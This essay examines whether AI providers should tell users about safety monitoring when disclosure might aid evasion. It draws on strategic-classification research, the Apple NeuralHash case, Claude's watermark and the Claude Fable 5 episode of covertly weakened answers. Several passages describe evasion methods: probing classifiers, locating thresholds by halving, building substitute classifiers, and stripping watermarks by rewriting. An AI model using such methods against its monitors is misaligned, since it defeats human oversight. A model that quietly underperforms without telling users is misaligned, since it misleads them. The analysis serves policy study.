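# Telling users about AI safety monitoring when disclosure may help people evade it

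## What AI providers monitor, what they can disclose, and the argument for silence

In safety monitoring, software and people check what users send to an AI service and what they get back, to find misuse or danger. OpenAI monitors its chatbot ChatGPT, Anthropic monitors its chatbot Claude, and Microsoft monitors the OpenAI models that businesses use through its Azure cloud. The providers look for fraud, spam, child sexual abuse material, planned violence, hacking, and attempts to get help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The consequences for a user range from a blocked reply to a report to the police.

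Every provider has to decide how much to tell users about its monitoring. A woman who describes her divorce to a chatbot has good reason to want to know that an employee might read it. A chemistry teacher whose account is wrongly closed cannot contest the decision without knowing about it. But a fraudster who reads the same explanations may learn what to avoid, and companies give this as a reason for withholding details. The risk differs between a notice that monitoring exists, a description of how it works, and a message telling one user that the system has flagged them.

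### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a man tells a chatbot over several evenings that a former colleague ruined his career, and then asks how to find out where that colleague parks on weekday mornings. He may be writing a thriller, venting or planning an attack. The provider does not know which, and it has too many conversations for its staff to read all of them.

The first check comes from a classifier, an automated system that scores a message or conversation for signs of a prohibited use. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are versions of Claude that it has prompted or specially trained, and several can run at once during a chat, each checking for one type of harm. A provider can give such a system more than the latest message. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists six possible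 inputs: the user's prompt, the model's first draft of a reply (which the user may never see), the conversation so far, the user's past conversations, other users' past conversations, and background information about the user. The question about parking is worrying only in light of the earlier evenings. The paper adds that a provider may leave some inputs out for reasons of privacy, convenience or cost.

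A provider blocks, reviews or reports only when a score passes a set threshold. A low threshold catches more misuse but also produces more false positives, which are lawful or permitted uses flagged by mistake. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested a classifier that Anthropic had built with the agency on hundreds of synthetic prompts. It caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, whereas dangerous conversations make up a far smaller share of real traffic. If a hundred out of ten million conversations were dangerous, a classifier that caught 95 per cent of them and wrongly flagged one lawful conversation in a thousand would produce 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. When Anthropic used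 its nuclear classifier on live conversations, it flagged some harmless discussions of news from the Middle East. A further automated step, which summarises several flagged conversations and examines them together, cleared them.

When the threshold is passed, the provider may immediately block the reply, add instructions that steer the model towards a safer answer, or hand the request to a less capable model, which is called fallback. The system may also flag the message or account for further action. Flagging is how a conversation reaches human review, in which the provider's staff or contractors read it. Microsoft usually has a language model check the flagged material again first, and authorised employees may read it if that model is not confident enough. For ChatGPT, trained reviewers consider the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over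 time, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). In the case of the aggrieved man, a reviewer might find the outline of a novel earlier in the conversation.

The reviewer would then dismiss the flag. If the messages had broken the rules, the provider could have warned the man, restricted his account or banned him, in which case he could have appealed. If they had pointed to an imminent and credible danger to the colleague, the provider could have gone to the police. Providers report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. Anthropic states in *Our Approach to User Safety* that it may also temporarily make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules.

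Some misuse can't be seen in any single conversation. A propaganda campaign, for example, may consist of thousands of harmless-looking requests for social media posts. Anthropic's investigators therefore look for patterns across accounts, like unusual spikes in activity, and compare them with outside evidence, such as posts on hacker forums.

### Five kinds of disclosure

A provider could disclose something about nearly all of these steps, either publicly or only to the person concerned. Claude provides an example of each.

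General notice means telling all users that monitoring exists, what it is for and what can follow from it. Anthropic tells Claude's users that detection models flag potentially harmful content and that its filters may block a response. OpenAI also gives notice in its *Europe privacy policy*, which mentions "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" in a list of the purposes for which the company uses personal data, where a user could easily miss it.

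Rule disclosure means publishing which uses are prohibited and what the penalties are. For example, Anthropic publishes a Usage Policy for Claude that prohibits uses such as child exploitation content and deceptive activities related to elections, and lists penalties from warnings to bans.

Method disclosure goes further and reveals how detection works, through the signals, the thresholds or the code. In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, Anthropic told users of that 2025 version of Claude, in general terms, what kinds of innocent text its weapons filters tended to mistake for attempts at concealment. The amount of detail varies widely. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* names the types of tool in use, such as classifiers and blocklists, without further detail. Anthropic explained how it built and tested the nuclear classifier but did not list the risk indicators that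 the government had supplied. OpenAI went furthest in October 2025, when it released two classifiers for anyone to download, including their weights, the numerical settings that determine what a model does.

In individual notice, the provider tells a particular user that it has flagged, restricted or reported them, with or without giving reasons. According to Anthropic's help pages, banned Claude users find an appeal form when they log in. Anthropic also sends warnings to users whose prompts it believes are breaking the rules. OpenAI commits to less, stating only that it "may" notify users of the details and reasons.

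Finally, aggregate reporting means publishing totals and error rates for flags, bans, appeals and reports to authorities. From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In the previous half-year, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. Bans rose almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3 per cent to about 11 per cent. An outsider can see that something changed but not what, because the totals combine bans for misuse with bans on other grounds, such as opening an account from an unsupported country. The totals also don't give the rate of false positives, because fewer than 4 per cent of bans led to an appeal. The headline figures for the same months in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* cover government requests for data and 126,597 reports to NCMEC,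 but not total bans or appeals.

### The argument for silence

Companies do withhold safety information on the ground that it would help the wrong people. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic blacked out some passages because it expected them to "directly increase misuse-related risk", and others for commercial reasons. It arranged for some outside reviewers to see the full text and to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Applied to the monitoring of users, the case for keeping quiet rests on four premises:

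1. People intent on misuse read what the provider discloses, or infer it.
2. They can change their behaviour cheaply without giving up their aim.
3. The provider cannot make up the resulting loss at an acceptable cost.
4. The harm that escapes detection outweighs what disclosure gives to other users.

The argument needs all four.

Providers report from experience that hostile users pay attention to safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes sophisticated actors who "continuously test our safeguards". One way to do this is probing, which means sending repeated requests to learn from the responses what a classifier blocks. Probing is evidence that hostile users pay attention, but it also complicates the argument for silence, because the more people can find out by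 trial and error, the less a published description adds to what they know.

Knowing about monitoring helps people evade it only if they can act on what they know. Evasion means changing wording, accounts or behaviour to avoid detection while keeping the prohibited aim, and its difficulty depends on what the detector measures. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) examines the claim that people will "game" a decision-making algorithm once they know how it works. Such an algorithm relies on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what the decision-maker wants to know. Cofone and Strandburg consider how closely the proxy is tied to that underlying fact, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it leads to a mistaken decision. A list of forbidden words is a loose proxy for fraud, and a fraudster can avoid it by using synonyms. A request for a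 working weapon design is close to the misuse itself, so a person who drops the request has largely dropped the aim. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that harmful gaming is possible in fewer situations than defenders of secrecy suppose.

Their analysis predates today's chatbots, and AI has since made some kinds of adaptation much easier. Anthropic describes how the operators of an espionage campaign, which it links to Russia, used AI to automatically rebuild and redeploy their hacking tools whenever security software detected them. That software protected the victims' computers and was not part of Anthropic's monitoring, but a user could similarly automate rewording requests to get past a chatbot's classifier.

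Security engineers have long asked whether a system can stay secure after its design is disclosed. In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military communication system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies this principle to AI. It distinguishes relying mainly on secrecy, which the principle warns against, from using secrecy as one measure among several. The principle does not require anyone to publish every detail. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) proposes a monitor designed to work even if attackers know its method, as long as they don't have its key.

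Other remedies are to retrain the classifier, hire more reviewers or check users' identities, but each costs money or reduces privacy. Specialists disagreed about the risks and benefits when OpenAI released its two classifiers. Nolan (2025) interviewed three of them for *OpenAI's new safety tools*. David Krueger of the research institute Mila said the release would make it easier to develop ways round such safeguards. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected it to cause problems at first but lead to stronger defences in the long run. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought determined attackers would succeed in any case, but open tools would help developers stop the less determined. Mavroudis's answer does not address how much damage people might do before the defences improve, which matters far more for biological weapons than for spam.

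Several interests of users and the public favor disclosure. The most obvious is privacy, since people who know that staff may read their conversations can decide what to type, and in some places the law requires providers to tell them. Notice also lets people correct errors. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in half a year because the users concerned knew about them and appealed. Users may lose trust in a company if they discover a practice it kept from them. Disclosure can also deter people from trying prohibited uses, although it may have a chilling effect, in which lawful users avoid lawful activity because they know or fear that they are being watched. Finally, disclosure lets outsiders check what companies do. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argues that companies should have to publish their standards for escalating a case beyond a ban and yearly totals of their disclosures to the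 police. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) shows what publication can reveal. It drew on a risk report in which Anthropic itself disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had not run on those chats for eleven months.

The four premises may hold for one kind of disclosure and fail for another. A sentence about monitoring in a privacy policy gives a fraudster a reason to be careful but no hint of what to change. A copy of the classifier would let the same person test different wordings in private until one passed. Published rules are meant to make most users adapt their behavior, though a few will search the rules for gaps. A ban notice confirms that an attempt failed, and any reasons it gives may help an innocent user appeal or a guilty one try again. Half-yearly totals are published months after the event and need not mention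 any method.

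## How much a detector loses when its workings are known

In strategic classification, one party publishes a rule for sorting people, and the people then change whatever the rule measures, which takes them some effort or money. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with school admissions. The number of books in a family's home is a good predictor of how a child will do at school, so a school might use it to choose pupils. Parents who learned of this could fill an attic with unread books, and the number would soon predict very little.

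Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game between two players. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier, f, which accepts or rejects each person. Contestant, who represents everyone being classified, sees f and may change a person's features from x to y at a cost of c(x, y). Rejection counts as −1 and acceptance as +1, so a person who turns a rejection into an acceptance gains 2, and will make the change if it costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the share of people whom f classifies correctly after any changes, where the correct answer depends on their original features. The best classifier for Jury is therefore often different from the one that would work best if nobody changed their features.

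For a chatbot, acceptance means that a message passes without a flag, and users may lose something by changing a request to get it accepted. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam, where the losses are similar. They used 7,076 short posts, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviews of local places. They chose 15 measurable features and estimated how much a spammer would lose by changing each one. A spammer loses almost nothing by writing a longer message, but removing a web link can defeat the purpose of the post. They then simulated spammers who altered their posts to get past a classifier. A classifier that took these losses into account did better than a standard one, even when the spammers made only small changes and even when the researchers' estimates were somewhat wrong. No real spammers took part, and real ones may think of changes that the 15 features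 do not capture.

### Paying for disclosure in false positives

An invented example shows what a provider could lose. Suppose 10,000 people use a service and 100 of them are trying to misuse it. A classifier gives every user a score from 0 to 100, and the provider flags anyone who scores 70 or more. This catches 90 of the misusers but also flags 99 of the 9,900 lawful users, or 1 per cent. Of the 189 flags, 90 are correct, or 48 per cent.

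Now the misusers find out about the threshold, and each lowers their score by 10 points while keeping the same aim. Fifty of the 90 had scored between 70 and 79 and now escape detection. The provider catches the other 40 and still flags the 99 lawful users, so only 29 per cent of its flags are correct.

The provider can respond by lowering the threshold to 60. Anyone who scored 70 or more before the change still scores at least 60, so the provider catches the same 90 misusers as at the start. But the lawful users have not changed what they write, and 396 of them score 60 or more, so the share of correct flags falls to 19 per cent.

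| | Misusers caught | Lawful users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 70, unknown to users | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Threshold of 70, known to misusers | 40 | 99 | 29% |
| Threshold of 60, known to misusers | 90 | 396 | 19% |

The provider has recovered all the detection it lost, but it now wrongly flags 297 more lawful users than before, or about six for each of the 50 misusers it catches again. Whether this is acceptable depends mostly on what a flag leads to. If a reviewer takes a quick look and dismisses it, the false positives take up some staff time and intrude somewhat on users' privacy. If the provider bans people automatically, 297 more lawful users lose their accounts. Anthropic had to make a similar tradeoff between visibility and false positives for one of the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5.

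The result also depends on how far the misusers can lower their scores. If they could lower them by 30 points instead of 10, the provider would need a threshold of 40 to catch the same 90 people, and it might have to flag a large part of its lawful users. Choosing a good rule can also be hard. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where the cost of a change has a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless a huge class of problems that seem intractable can also be solved quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) examines what a provider can still compute if it settles for a rule that it can't improve by small adjustments.

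The example has so far assumed that lawful users don't change their behaviour. If they also knew the threshold and could lower their scores by 10 points, a threshold of 60 would flag only the 99 of them who had originally scored 70 or more, and the share of correct flags would return to 48 per cent. Publication would then not have made the detector less accurate, though many innocent people would have had to watch their wording.

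Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, count that effort as a loss. In one of their examples, a pass mark of 50 perfectly separates the qualified from the unqualified as long as nobody manipulates their score. The examiner raises the mark to 52 to keep out people who would push their scores up. People with 50 or 51 points are qualified, but they now have to make an effort to reach 52. A nurse who asks a chatbot about overdoses is in a similar position if she has to learn which phrasing won't trigger the classifier.

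### When secrecy makes a detector less accurate

When a rule is secret, people still adapt, but to their best guess of it. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often learn a rule from the decisions it produces. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied how this guessing affects accuracy. They imagine a lender that chooses a rule, f, by Hardt and colleagues' method, which assumes that applicants will adapt to f. If the lender publishes f, applicants respond to f itself. If it keeps f secret, they respond to their own estimate, g, based on a sample of past decisions, perhaps those their friends received. The "price of opacity" is the lender's error rate when f is secret minus its error rate when f is public, or err(f, g) − err(f, f). When the price is above zero, the lender would have made fewer mistakes by publishing f.

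Ghalme and colleagues measured the effect of keeping a lender's decision rule secret, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a US website where people lend to one another. They simulated applicants altering six features that they could plausibly change, such as credit card use and the number of credit enquiries. When applicants had seen only a few past decisions, secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points. The increase was still about 4 points when every applicant had seen 4,096 decisions, far more than anyone could collect from friends.

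The loss is large because many applicants end up just on the right side of the line. Changing a feature takes money or effort, so they aim to do no more than they need to. A small mistake about where the line is then leaves many of them on the wrong side. Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy must reduce accuracy if the share of people whose outcome depends on knowing the rule is more than twice the lender's error rate under publication. For example, if a published rule gets 5 per cent of cases wrong, secrecy must reduce accuracy when more than 10 per cent of applicants would be accepted if the rule were published but rejected if it were secret.

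In the model, secrecy hurts every applicant whose outcome it changes, including those who deserved a loan. When applicants had little information, the lender using a secret rule rejected roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved under a published one. One simulated applicant would have got her loan if she had left her application unchanged. But nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged what the lender wanted, changed her application and was refused too. Applicants with few contacts generally did badly.

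This seriously challenges the idea that secrecy is always the safe choice, but it doesn't show that publishing is always better. Ghalme and colleagues constructed a population for which secrecy improved accuracy no matter how many decisions people had seen. Their price of opacity also compares two lenders that have both prepared for applicants who adapt. A lender that used an ordinary rule and actually kept it secret could do better than either.

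The finding does apply to a provider that sets its threshold to allow for evasion and then keeps it secret. In the invented example, such a provider might choose a threshold of 60. If the threshold stays secret, misusers do not lower their scores, and the provider catches between 90 and 100 of them. It also flags 396 lawful users, who don't know what they could have done differently. Only about a fifth of its flags are correct, because the provider accepted extra false flags to guard against evasion that didn't happen.

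Lending also differs from safety monitoring in what people can do with the information. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) presents a model in which publishing an algorithm benefits the firm under a broad set of conditions and can sometimes improve its predictions. That is plausible where people can become what the firm is looking for. A borrower who learns that late payments count against her can become a better borrower by paying on time. Someone who wants help with a fraud would have to give up the fraud to improve in this way.

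### Where to announce the patrol

Disclosure would be worth a good deal of lost detection if it persuaded people to give up. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2004; journal version 2006) is an economic model of when police should tell drivers where they are patrolling. The answer depends on the number of police and the size of the fine.

Suppose that speeding for one mile of a 100-mile road is worth $10 to a driver, and that the fine is $100. If the police keep the locations of five patrols secret, and each patrol covers one mile, a driver who speeds for a mile has a 5 per cent chance of a fine, an expected loss of $5. Speeding is worth more than that, so drivers speed on all 100 miles. If the police announce where the patrols are, drivers slow down on those five miles and speed only on the other 95.

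With 15 patrols, the police should instead keep the locations secret. The expected fine for speeding is now $15 a mile, so speeding no longer pays and drivers obey the limit everywhere. If the police announced the locations, drivers would know they could safely speed on the other 85 miles. Lazear therefore recommends announcing locations when police are few, and keeping them secret when police are plentiful or when the fine is high compared with the gain from speeding. By the same logic, he argues that pupils who find learning difficult learn more if they know what will be in the exam, while quick learners learn more if they have to prepare for anything.

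Keeping patrol locations secret deters speeding in this model only because drivers know roughly how many patrols there are and what the fine is. Drivers who had never heard of speed patrols would speed, however many there were. A provider that wanted the benefit of Lazear's secret patrols would therefore have to give general notice of its monitoring and publish the penalties, keeping secret only the details of where and how it looks. Since software can check every conversation, providers are usually closer to the case of plentiful police, which favours this combination. A provider that could monitor only for a few dangers, or only a small part of its traffic, would have more reason to disclose what it monitors.

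The model's weak point is its assumption that the driver knows the odds of being caught and weighs them. Someone who is planning a killing may not care about losing a chatbot account, and a person who can open a new account in two minutes loses little when the old one is closed. A theoretical model also cannot establish whether people change their behavior after reading a warning. Researchers have studied that question by warning computer intruders that someone is watching them.

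### What an evader can use

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as a deliberate change that affects an algorithm's estimate without affecting the quality the algorithm is supposed to estimate. If a health insurer tracks exercise and food purchases, a customer who straps the fitness tracker to a dog and buys carrots only to throw them away is gaming the insurer. Not every change of behaviour in response to a rule is a problem, though, and a customer who starts to run and eat vegetables is not gaming the insurer.

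Bambauer and Zarsky describe four tactics, each of which has a counterpart on an AI service. People can avoid the system, for instance by using a model that runs on their own computer. They can alter their conduct, as when a user rewords a request. They can alter the input by lying, for example about their profession. They can also obfuscate, flooding the system with misleading signals so that the real ones are hard to find.

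Their example of drug couriers suggests that guilty people may know more about a secret rule than the innocent people it flags by mistake. Under a US programme called Operation Pipeline, police guidelines listed signs that a driver might be carrying drugs, such as a keyring with a single key, bags from fast-food restaurants and an air freshener. A smuggling ring could avoid showing these signs by adding keys, tidying the car and leaving the air freshener at home. It could also track where police had stopped its drivers and choose other roads. An innocent family with hamburger wrappers on the back seat would have no such experience to learn from.

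According to Bambauer and Zarsky, police have better ways to counter evasion than secrecy. They can wait at bridges, which couriers cannot easily avoid, or use dogs, which can smell some drugs even if the courier knows about the dogs and changes his behavior. Other options are to collect more data, change the model often or add some randomness. Frequent changes, however, make it harder for lawful users to predict how they will be judged.

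Cofone and Strandburg are more sceptical about the threat. They argue that even when a proxy is only loosely tied to what it measures and people can alter it, they will not game it unless the changes are worth making, both individually and in combination. A smuggler could avoid suspicion by buying plane tickets two weeks ahead with a credit card, but this may not be worthwhile if the business relies on late bookings and cash to stay hidden.

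A decision-maker can therefore often disclose part of a system safely. Banks tell customers which features affect a credit decision but not how much weight each one has. Someone who knows that an algorithm uses 30 features but not how it combines them will find it hard to work out which ones to change. Cofone and Strandburg also see little risk in revealing what an algorithm is meant to predict, because people cannot change the decision-maker's choice of target, while the public can debate whether it is sensible.

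A provider could apply this to monitoring by publishing what each classifier looks for and which kinds of data it uses, while withholding the thresholds and weights. Lawful users would learn, for instance, whether a classifier could use last month's conversations to judge a new message. Knowing which data is used would also give misusers some help, since they might spread a project over several accounts, but much less than having the classifier itself.

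Cofone and Strandburg's argument that complexity makes gaming difficult fits chatbots less well than the decisions they mostly have in mind, which are about jobs, loans and parole. People face those decisions rarely and wait a long time for the answer. Complexity is a weaker defence against chatbot users, who can experiment by probing a classifier every few seconds. Tying the signal more closely to the misuse still works. Cofone and Strandburg recommend this as the alternative to secrecy, and suspect that some decision-makers exaggerate the threat of gaming because secrecy is cheaper, or because it hides bias and careless design.

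### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

Cryptographers have long used published methods. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, under which a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it is public except its key, the secret value used to scramble and unscramble messages. A modern key of 128 binary digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. The owner picks the key at random, so knowing the method gives no hint of it. If the key leaks, the owner picks another and keeps the same method. Publishing the method also lets experts everywhere study it and report its faults.

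A learned classifier's threshold and weights can also be kept secret, but they don't protect it as well as a key protects a cipher. A whole-number threshold between 0 and 100 has about a hundred possible values, while a cryptographic key can have about 10³⁸. Someone who could set their message's score precisely and see whether each attempt passed would find the threshold in seven attempts by halving the range each time. Real users have less control than that, but the threshold is still far easier to find than a key.

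A classifier's weights contain far more information than a threshold, but they are not random. Training sets them to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so another classifier trained for the same task on similar examples will agree with the first on most messages. An outsider can therefore learn something about a secret classifier by building a substitute. Every response to a user also reveals a little about which requests the classifier treats as harmful. An evader needs only one harmful request to pass, so they do not need to recover the weights.

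A leaked classifier is also harder to replace than a leaked cryptographic key. The provider can train a new classifier, but it has to do the same job and will probably share many of the old one's blind spots, so methods that evaded the old one would usually still work. Keeping a classifier secret can slow people down, which may be worthwhile, but it doesn't give the kind of protection that a secret key does.

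### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021, Apple announced that it planned to check photos US customers uploaded to its iCloud storage service for known images of child sexual abuse. The system combined strong cryptography with a learned component. Before each upload, a neural network on the customer's phone, called NeuralHash, would turn the photo into a short code that would normally stay the same if the photo was resized or compressed. The phone would then compare the code with an encrypted list of codes for images that child protection organisations had already identified.

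The cryptography prevented the phone's owner from learning whether a photo had matched, and prevented Apple from reading any matches until an account had about 30. Apple's staff would then look at the matching images and, if the matches were correct, close the account and report it to NCMEC.

Apple published much of this in advance, including how NeuralHash worked, the cryptographic protocol, the threshold of 30, and its estimate that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year. It kept the list of codes unreadable and did not disclose the details of a second matching function that would run on its own servers as a further check.

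Apple could not keep its NeuralHash image-matching function secret, because it had to run on the phones of the people it would check. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had found a version of it in existing iPhone software and published a way to rebuild it. Within about a day of that, researchers had produced two plainly different images with the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the final version, and that a second function and human reviewers would catch false matches. The researchers had exploited the learned part of the system, where Kerckhoffs's principle helps least, without breaking the cryptography.

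That early scrutiny helped Apple's customers, who could learn about a possible source of false matches before any account depended on the system. It would also have helped anyone who wanted to disrupt the system. No one can know how many offenders would have exploited what it revealed, because Apple never switched the system on. The simplest way to avoid the system required no technical knowledge, since it covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud and customers could turn uploads off. Apple could not have described the plan honestly without telling people this.

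Apple dropped its plan because publication let people see what it intended to build and they objected, not because they evaded the detector. The objectors included more than 90 civil society organisations and many security researchers and customers. Their main fear was that a government could force Apple to search for other kinds of image, such as political material, once the system was in place. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning private photos would create new openings for data thieves and might lead to demands for broader surveillance.

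### Claude's watermark

Claude's text watermark follows Kerckhoffs's principle more closely. The watermark is a pattern in a reply's wording that lets a detector estimate whether Claude helped write the text, but it does not identify the user. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced it in August as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports that providers had until 2 December to bring their older models into line.

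A language model writes one word at a time and often has several good candidates for the next one. After "The weather today was cold and", either "overcast" or "grey" would do, and normally a random number determines the choice. With the watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the last few words. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, explains that the key and the recent words produce a starting number, which is used to score each candidate, and the model favours candidates with good scores. Because the scores change with the preceding words, the model may choose "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in another, and a reader notices nothing.

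Someone who has the key can recalculate the scores and count how often the text contains the favoured word. Suppose, to simplify, that each choice is between two equally good words. An unmarked text will then contain the favoured word about half the time. With 100 choices, fewer than one unmarked text in a million will contain the favoured word in 75 or more of them. With only ten choices, about one in 18 will contain it in eight or more, so the watermark is unreliable in short passages. It is also sparse in computer code and factual statements, where there is often only one right word.

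Anthropic has said publicly that it marks text with a version of SynthID-Text, a technique Google DeepMind published in 2024, and it keeps only the key secret. It also restricts who can use its detector. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is open to eligible organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to companies that must check their own output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. Wider access could make the mark easier to evade, whether or not that is why Anthropic limits it now. Someone with unlimited use of the detector could edit a text and test it repeatedly until the mark no longer showed, without learning the key.

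Keeping the key secret stops outsiders from reading the watermark and makes it hard for them to forge one, but it does not stop them from destroying it. Anthropic acknowledges that light editing will probably leave some of the watermark in place and that a complete rewrite will remove it. Disclosing this gives little help to people trying to evade detection, because they can rewrite a text without the key or a description of the method. The disclosure is useful to teachers and editors, who might otherwise take the absence of a mark as proof that a human wrote the text.

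Anthropic can watermark Claude's replies with a secret random pattern because it controls how Claude chooses words. It does not control what users type, so a misuse classifier has no such pattern to look for in a request for help with a fraud. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* proposes a monitor that tries to get around this by tying detection to a secret key and to the model's internal activity, which the provider does control. If that approach holds up against determined users, a provider could lose much less by publishing how its monitor works. With an ordinary classifier, it has to assume that publishing anything about the signals and thresholds will reduce detection, increase false positives or cost money.

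## Claude Fable 5: a hidden safeguard made visible within two days

A provider that flags a request can refuse it or have a different model answer it. Users can see a refusal, but they may not notice a change of model unless the provider tells them. OpenAI faced two disputes over unannounced changes of this kind before Anthropic had a larger one over Claude Fable 5.

In early September 2025, OpenAI announced in a blog post that ChatGPT would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons longer before answering. Later that month, subscribers who had chosen the older GPT-4o found that a different model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT, explained on social media that the system switched models one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The blog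 post had given users general notice, but someone in a painful conversation had to suspect a switch before they could find out about it. Neither the post nor Turley's explanation gave a false positive rate.

The other dispute concerned Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, told users of the new GPT-5.3-Codex model that classifiers would look for suspicious cyber activity. It warned that security professionals might be affected while the company adjusted the system, but did not mention that a flagged user's requests might go to an older model. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted a later article in which the company acknowledged the rerouting and planned to add notifications to all versions of Codex. It is clear enough from this that the rerouting began before the notices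 did. The same user complained of "false triggers" that locked people out until they verified their identity, though one complaint can't show how common the errors were.

OpenAI now tells developers more. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a developer whose API access it has suspended for suspicious activity receives a specific error code and can ask for access back before the seven-day restriction ends. The company warns that it may occasionally flag legitimate security research. If a business doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier, one person's requests can cause everyone to lose access.

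### What the launch post left out

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. The two share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Its classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its outputs. When they found one, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. In its launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened. It admitted that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, and put the share of sessions in which Opus 4.8 took over at under 5 per cent.

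Anthropic described a further safeguard only in the system card, a 319-page document of test results and safety information. The safeguard applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models, such as designing specialised chips or the infrastructure for training. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, rather than hand them to another model, but it would answer less well and the user would see no sign of the change. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

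The card listed three possible methods: changing the prompt before it reached the model, using "steering vectors" to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and applying a small set of specially trained weights. Weakening a model in this way seems to have been hard to get right. Anthropic (2026) reports in a later version of the card that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, though it expected the safeguard it released to have little effect outside frontier development.

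Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Within those organisations, the share of requests affected could be much higher. If all the affected requests came from 0.1 per cent of organisations, and these used Claude as much as the average organisation, they would account for 0.1 per cent of traffic and the safeguard would weaken 30 per cent of their requests. If they used Claude ten times as much as the average, it would weaken 3 per cent. The estimate does not measure how often the safeguard acted by mistake.

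The system card gave two reasons for the restriction. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. Its terms of service also prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical barrier would hold back people who ignored the terms. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported a third reason, which Anthropic gave in a statement to Fortune after the launch. The United States and its allies had an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs on them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries improve their chips. These reasons concern whether to restrict the work, but they don't explain why restricted users should not be told.

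The launch post made the omission worse. It listed the areas the classifiers covered but left this one out. It also stated that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. Readers would have taken this to cover every session without a notice, but sessions with quietly weakened answers had no fallback either. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay from the day after the launch that presents both sides, calls the omission "quite misleading".

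### Objections and reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that criticism began within hours and came from former employees and from people who usually disagree about AI safety. Much of it was about the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic kept using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, which would widen its lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopoly. The blogger mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, noted that Anthropic had trained its own models on the open internet before it set out to stop others from learning from Claude.

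Other critics cared more about the concealment. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic had the right to filter cybersecurity and biology openly, even if the filters were frustrating. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic had not also used an ordinary classifier for AI research.

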